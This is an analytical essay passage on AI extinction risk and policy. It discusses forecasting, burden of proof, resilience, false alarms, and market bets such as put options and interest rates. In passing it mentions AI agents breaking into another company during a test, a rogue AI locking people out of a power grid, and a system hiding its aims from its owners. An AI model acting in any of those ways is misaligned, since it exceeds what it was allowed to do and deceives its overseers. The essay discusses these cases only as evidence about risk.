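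Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Researchers could test people on rare events alone. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been exaggerating, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The researchers would still have to assume that skill at forecasting plane crashes or epidemics carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about this are justified.

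Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anybody who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a figure near the top of her range. They deliberately leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but a government that corrected only for exaggeration would end up with too low an estimate.

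Someone can reject probability estimates of extinction from AI and still take the danger seriously. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the news site Talking Points Memo compared such estimates to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory. It still treated extinction as a real risk, and suggested that people think harder about disasters they can picture, such as a rogue AI locking everyone out of the power grid in the Pacific Northwest.

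### Acting without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". In the earlier two-state table, slowing down wastes 4 if AI is safe, so their rule would exclude it however dangerous AI might be. But slowing down was the better option in that table whenever the chance of danger was above 0.7%. A government following the rule would act as if it believed the chance was below 0.7%, without having to defend that figure. A commenter under the essay similarly asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high.

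Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that acting as if something were true is different from believing it. A jury may acquit a man it thinks is probably guilty, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *W* is the harm of wrongly restricting someone and *G* is the harm of wrongly leaving them alone, the restriction is justified when the probability of danger is above

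*W* / (*W* + *G*)

Blackstone's ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. The AI table gives 4/604, or 0.7%. Someone who thinks, like Cowen, that giving the state more power is a serious harm in itself can raise *W*. Raising it from 4 to 60 makes the threshold 9%. To reach 50%, she would have to think that wrongly slowing AI down was as bad as wrongly going ahead with a dangerous AI. So concern for liberty can justify asking the worriers for more evidence, but the amount required depends on what is at stake, and much less is required for extinction than for burglary.

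AI companies have the most capable models and the records of what went wrong in testing, so an outsider may be unable to prove a danger that a developer could easily check for. Courts sometimes deal with this kind of problem by shifting the burden of proof to whoever has the information.

The demand for proof also applies to Cowen's forecasts of AI's benefits, and to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which they promised to defend in a later essay. No reference class, tested theory or track record supports either. Cowen has become more willing to forecast since 2023. In August 2026, he wrote in The Free Press that AI has a "clear path for further progress". He also signed a statement that year, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, saying that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both enormous wealth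 and large-scale job losses.

An opponent of restrictions can avoid this inconsistency by relying on liberty alone. If people may build what they like until somebody shows it is harmful, they don't need to prove it will do any good. This argument is less convincing when the builders put other people at risk. If a chemist is mixing untested explosives in a block of flats, his neighbours can reasonably ask him to stop before anyone has calculated the chance of an explosion.

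In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a broader policy in which governments make reducing uncertainty a major goal and rely on resilience against catastrophes. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, its likely harms will include inequality, and drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

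Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A power grid that engineers can run by hand is useful whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a criminal gang or a foreign army. It might also stop an AI system on its way to taking control. But resilience partly means being able to recover, and nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, and they don't put a probability on the others. A median outcome without catastrophe isn't a reason to go without precautions, just as expecting no fire this year isn't a reason to go without home insurance.

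### When false alarms count

If the people worried about AI have the burden of proof, their record seems relevant, and they have been warning for years without a catastrophe. Alexander argues that this shows less than it appears to. In an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) also carried, he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug and a doctor who warns him that 100 mg might not be safe. He takes it and is fine. She then warns him against 250 mg and 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander's point is that she never predicted that any particular dose would kill him, only that it might.

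The patient's survival is still some evidence. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that some dose up to 1,000 mg would kill him, and thinks the fatal dose is equally likely to fall in any of the ten 100 mg steps. His dose then goes up one step at a time.

| Safe steps so far | Chance that the drug is deadly by 1,000 mg | Chance that the next step kills him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
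| 8 | 64% | 32% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

Each safe step makes the drug less likely to be deadly at all, but makes the next step more dangerous. The patient noticed only the first effect. But the table depends on the doctor's belief that she would know by 1,000 mg. If she thought the fatal dose could be in any of a thousand steps, nine safe ones would hardly change either figure. No realistic number of safe doses could then show that she was wrong, and her patient could fairly ask what evidence would.

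Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it is dangerous, so worriers can easily end up like this second doctor. They can avoid it by saying in advance how likely they think a disaster is at each stage. Suppose someone gives even odds to a worrier's theory and to a rival theory on which AI is harmless. If the worrier gave each of three new models an 80% chance of causing disaster, and none of them did, the credence in her theory should fall to

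0.2³ / (0.2³ + 1) ≈ 0.8%

If she had given each model a 5% chance, it should fall only to 46%.

Some past warnings were false alarms about other dangers. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is a reason to doubt predictions that a new model will flood the world with propaganda, but it is little evidence about the risk of losing control of much more capable systems. The open letter called for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since released many such models. Since the letter didn't claim that the next model would probably destroy civilisation, these releases should make someone who agreed with it only slightly less confident.

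A good doctor would also look for symptoms. If 500 mg had given the patient violent palpitations, he would have been wrong to say he was fine. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in July 2026, which is a similar symptom even though no catastrophe followed. Reassuring signs also count, including how friendly Alexander finds current language models. Both kinds of sign are better evidence about the next generation of systems than the fact that everybody is still alive.

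### Betting on catastrophe

Since 2023, Cowen has also asked the worriers why they aren't "short the market", meaning betting that prices will fall. An investor can go short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes a profit if the price has dropped. If the price rises instead, her potential loss is unlimited. Cowen's latest version avoids this by using put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays out only after a crash.

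In *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's money in ordinary investments. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers argued that betting on a market fall would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great alarm in which people could collect their winnings while still alive. He suspects that the worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't think AI will be so bad.

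This bet would test belief in a survivable crash rather than in sudden extinction. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put option that lets its buyer sell at 60 costs 1. If the index falls to 30, the put pays 30, so the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of such a crash during the year is 1/30, or about 3.3%. The chance of sudden extinction doesn't affect this calculation, because she couldn't use a payout if it happened. Someone who gives sudden extinction a 50% chance and a survivable crash a 1% chance therefore shouldn't buy the put, while someone who thinks extinction impossible but gives a crash a 10% chance should.

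The timing of a crash also matters. If someone expects a 10% chance of an AI crash at some unknown point in the next twenty years, the chance in any one year is about 0.5%, and each dollar she spends on these puts returns 15 cents on average. People buy insurance that loses money on average because money is worth more to them after a disaster, but even if a dollar were worth three times as much to her after a crash, she would get back only 45 cents' worth. Real puts may cost more or less than this, so whether Cowen's advice is sound depends on their price and on how soon she expects a crash.

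It also depends on how the disaster would unfold. Share prices would probably fall if AI systems caused a series of visible failures, or if alarmed governments banned new models. But share prices could keep rising if a system hid its aims while making its owners a lot of money. Cowen's claim about a stage of alarm has some support, because markets can fall on fear alone. *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a blog post by Citrini Research briefly shook share prices in February 2026. The post described a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% and sets off a financial crisis by 2028.

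Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gave a different answer to Cowen in September. The worriers he knows have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. He did well by following their tip to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and some of them recommend betting on a rapid rise in the whole market. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone, and the first belief matters much more to an investor. Yglesias concludes that, in market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing for them that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

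Cowen doesn't count such purchases as evidence of sincerity, since people who own shares can expect normal returns even if they are completely wrong about AI. He is right that a profit on Nvidia is no evidence that AI is deadly. It shows that the worriers were right that AI would become more important, which Cowen also believes. But this also weakens his test, because if people who expect great danger and people who expect great benefits have good reason to hold the same shares, their holdings don't reveal which they expect.

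A simple portfolio model supports Yglesias. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces part of an article from Model Thinking that considers an investor choosing between a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. The chance of doom affects how much she should save, but not how she should divide her savings, because an early death makes every asset equally useless to her. In the standard version with one risky share, the part of her savings to put into it is

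(*μ* − *r*) / (*ησ*²)

where *μ* is the share's expected return, *r* is the bond's, *σ* measures how much the share's return varies, and *η* is her risk aversion. With returns of 10% and 4%, a *σ* of 20% and an *η* of 2, she should put 75% into the share. The chance of extinction doesn't appear in the formula. It would matter only if doom tended to follow a crash, which is what Cowen assumes and Chivers doesn't.

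How the worriers save and borrow would be better evidence of what they believe. Someone who borrows $100,000 for thirty years and spends it now never repays the loan if the world ends in year ten. But this test works only for the most pessimistic people. A 5% chance of extinction over twenty years, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's figure, is about 0.26% a year, far too little to justify giving up a pension. A 50% chance within ten years is almost 7% a year, and someone who claims to believe that would need to explain why they are saving hard for old age.

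### Whether an agnostic can trust prices

Interest rates might show what investors as a whole expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to be good or bad. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more. A textbook formula for the real interest rate is

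*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *ηg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth they expect and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With *ρ* at 1%, *η* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they expect growth of 2% and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it rises to 8%.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and his co-authors wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were wrong, in which case believers in short timelines could have profited from the mistake. If the markets were right, low rates are evidence against both extinction and explosive growth in the near future, so they undermine step 5 of Cowen's argument as well as the forecasts of doom. A rise in rates alone wouldn't show which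 of the two investors expected.

Cowen's challenge doesn't depend on market prices being accurate. He is testing whether the worriers act on their beliefs, and he says that if markets are bad at pricing distant dangers, the worriers have even more reason to buy puts. But the test can't show how dangerous AI is, because people can be right about a danger and still not act on it, like a smoker who tells his children that cigarettes kill.

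An agnostic has a harder time treating calm markets as evidence of safety, because step 1 of Cowen's argument, if he meant it strictly, applies to traders too. He could answer, following Hayek, that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. That is a good reason to trust the price of wheat, since farmers and bakers each know something about it, but a price can't contain knowledge that nobody has. Share prices are a particularly poor guide to extinction, since a trader who expected it would gain nothing by selling early unless other people became alarmed before it happened. Cowen himself doesn't always defer to prices. He dismissed the Citrini post that moved them in February 2026 as "incorrect right off the bat".

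An agnostic could make an exception for the next few years, as Cowen does for short-run forecasts generally, and use market prices to judge how much investors expect AI companies to earn. But if she trusts prices about the distant future because they pool many opinions, she has no principled reason to ignore other pooled opinions, such as the 2022 tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI.
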